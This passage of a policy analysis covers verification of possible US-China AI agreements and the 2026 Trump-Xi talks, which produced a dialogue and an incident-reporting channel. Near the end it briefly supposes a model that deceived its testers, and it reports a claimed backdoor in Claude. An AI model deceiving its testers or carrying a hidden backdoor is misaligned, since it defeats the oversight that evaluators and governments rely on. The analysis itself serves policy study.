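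Ding studied such exchanges in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Countries can share a simple idea in one conversation, but sharing complicated safety systems takes long cooperation between engineers who trust each other. The United States had such contacts with Russian laboratories in the 1990s. It had fewer with Chinese laboratories, and these largely collapsed at the end of the decade after accusations of spying.

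AI agreements would probably fall into the same groups. A limit on the size of data centres resembles the launcher freeze, because outsiders can see buildings and power lines. They can't see what the computers are doing, so in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors would later compare with the developer's records. Inspectors would also have to know where all the chips were. This is easier while a few companies make almost all of them, so American controls that push China to build a separate chip industry could make a later agreement harder to verify.

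A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is more like the ban on biological weapons. A foreign observer can't tell whether an officer or a program chose a target, and an army could take the officer out of the decision with a software update. Sharing methods for testing AI models or preventing accidents is closest to the work on warheads. But a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful, so it is harder than it was with warheads to share safety methods without also sharing capability.

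### The talks between the United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to start a new AI dialogue, a Chinese spokesman told reporters (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026, *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters*).

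Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards for AI and that Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue to meet by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that both governments' statements included these two points. The Chinese statement also announced a memorandum on preventing crises between the two armed forces, but it was a page long and gave few details.

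The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips took effect. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on the military use of AI. The two governments have described the results differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
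| Incidents | A two-way channel for "SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Testing | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods | Xi wants closer coordination against safety risks |
| Military use | Humans take part in every military decision that involves AI, and no major operation starts without one | Xi said AI must always remain under human control; no specific military rule |

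The dialogue and the incident channel are the firmest results, because both governments announced them. The evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the report by China's state news agency Xinhua, does not mention it. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent said, so the Chinese may have chosen vaguer words. But because only the American side has described the pledge, the United States would have a weak basis for accusing China of breaking it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

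BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned one, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The agreement is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

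Bessent said that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, but the race models suggest otherwise. An army that waits for a person to approve an attack gives up some speed, and it will be more tempted to skip the wait if it thinks its opponent has done so. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the model, this means he wants a larger lead (*d*), while the dialogue is an attempt to lower enmity (*e*). Both can make a race safer, but chip controls and other steps to increase the lead may also raise enmity.

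The incident channel requires less of either side. Berkowitz reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first used it in a crisis in 1967, to avoid a clash between their navies during the Arab–Israeli war. Neither side had to verify anything, because both wanted to avoid a war by mistake. In 1971 they also agreed to report certain events immediately, such as an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

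The AI channel has no public list of this kind. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the two governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what happens after a warning. An escaped cyberweapon would presumably have to be reported, but it is less clear whether a company would have to report a model that had deceived its testers. That report might matter more for safety, but it would also show a rival how advanced the model was.

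Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue there would cover testing methods and the alert channel. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's interview mentions that the dialogue took place. Tsinghua CISS warns that distrust could undermine the dialogue. American officials have considered security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Each side could see the other's questions about model testing as an attempt to find weaknesses.

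Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments could agree there on a list of reportable incidents and name the offices that will answer the calls. That would be a modest result, but it would not require inspecting data centres.
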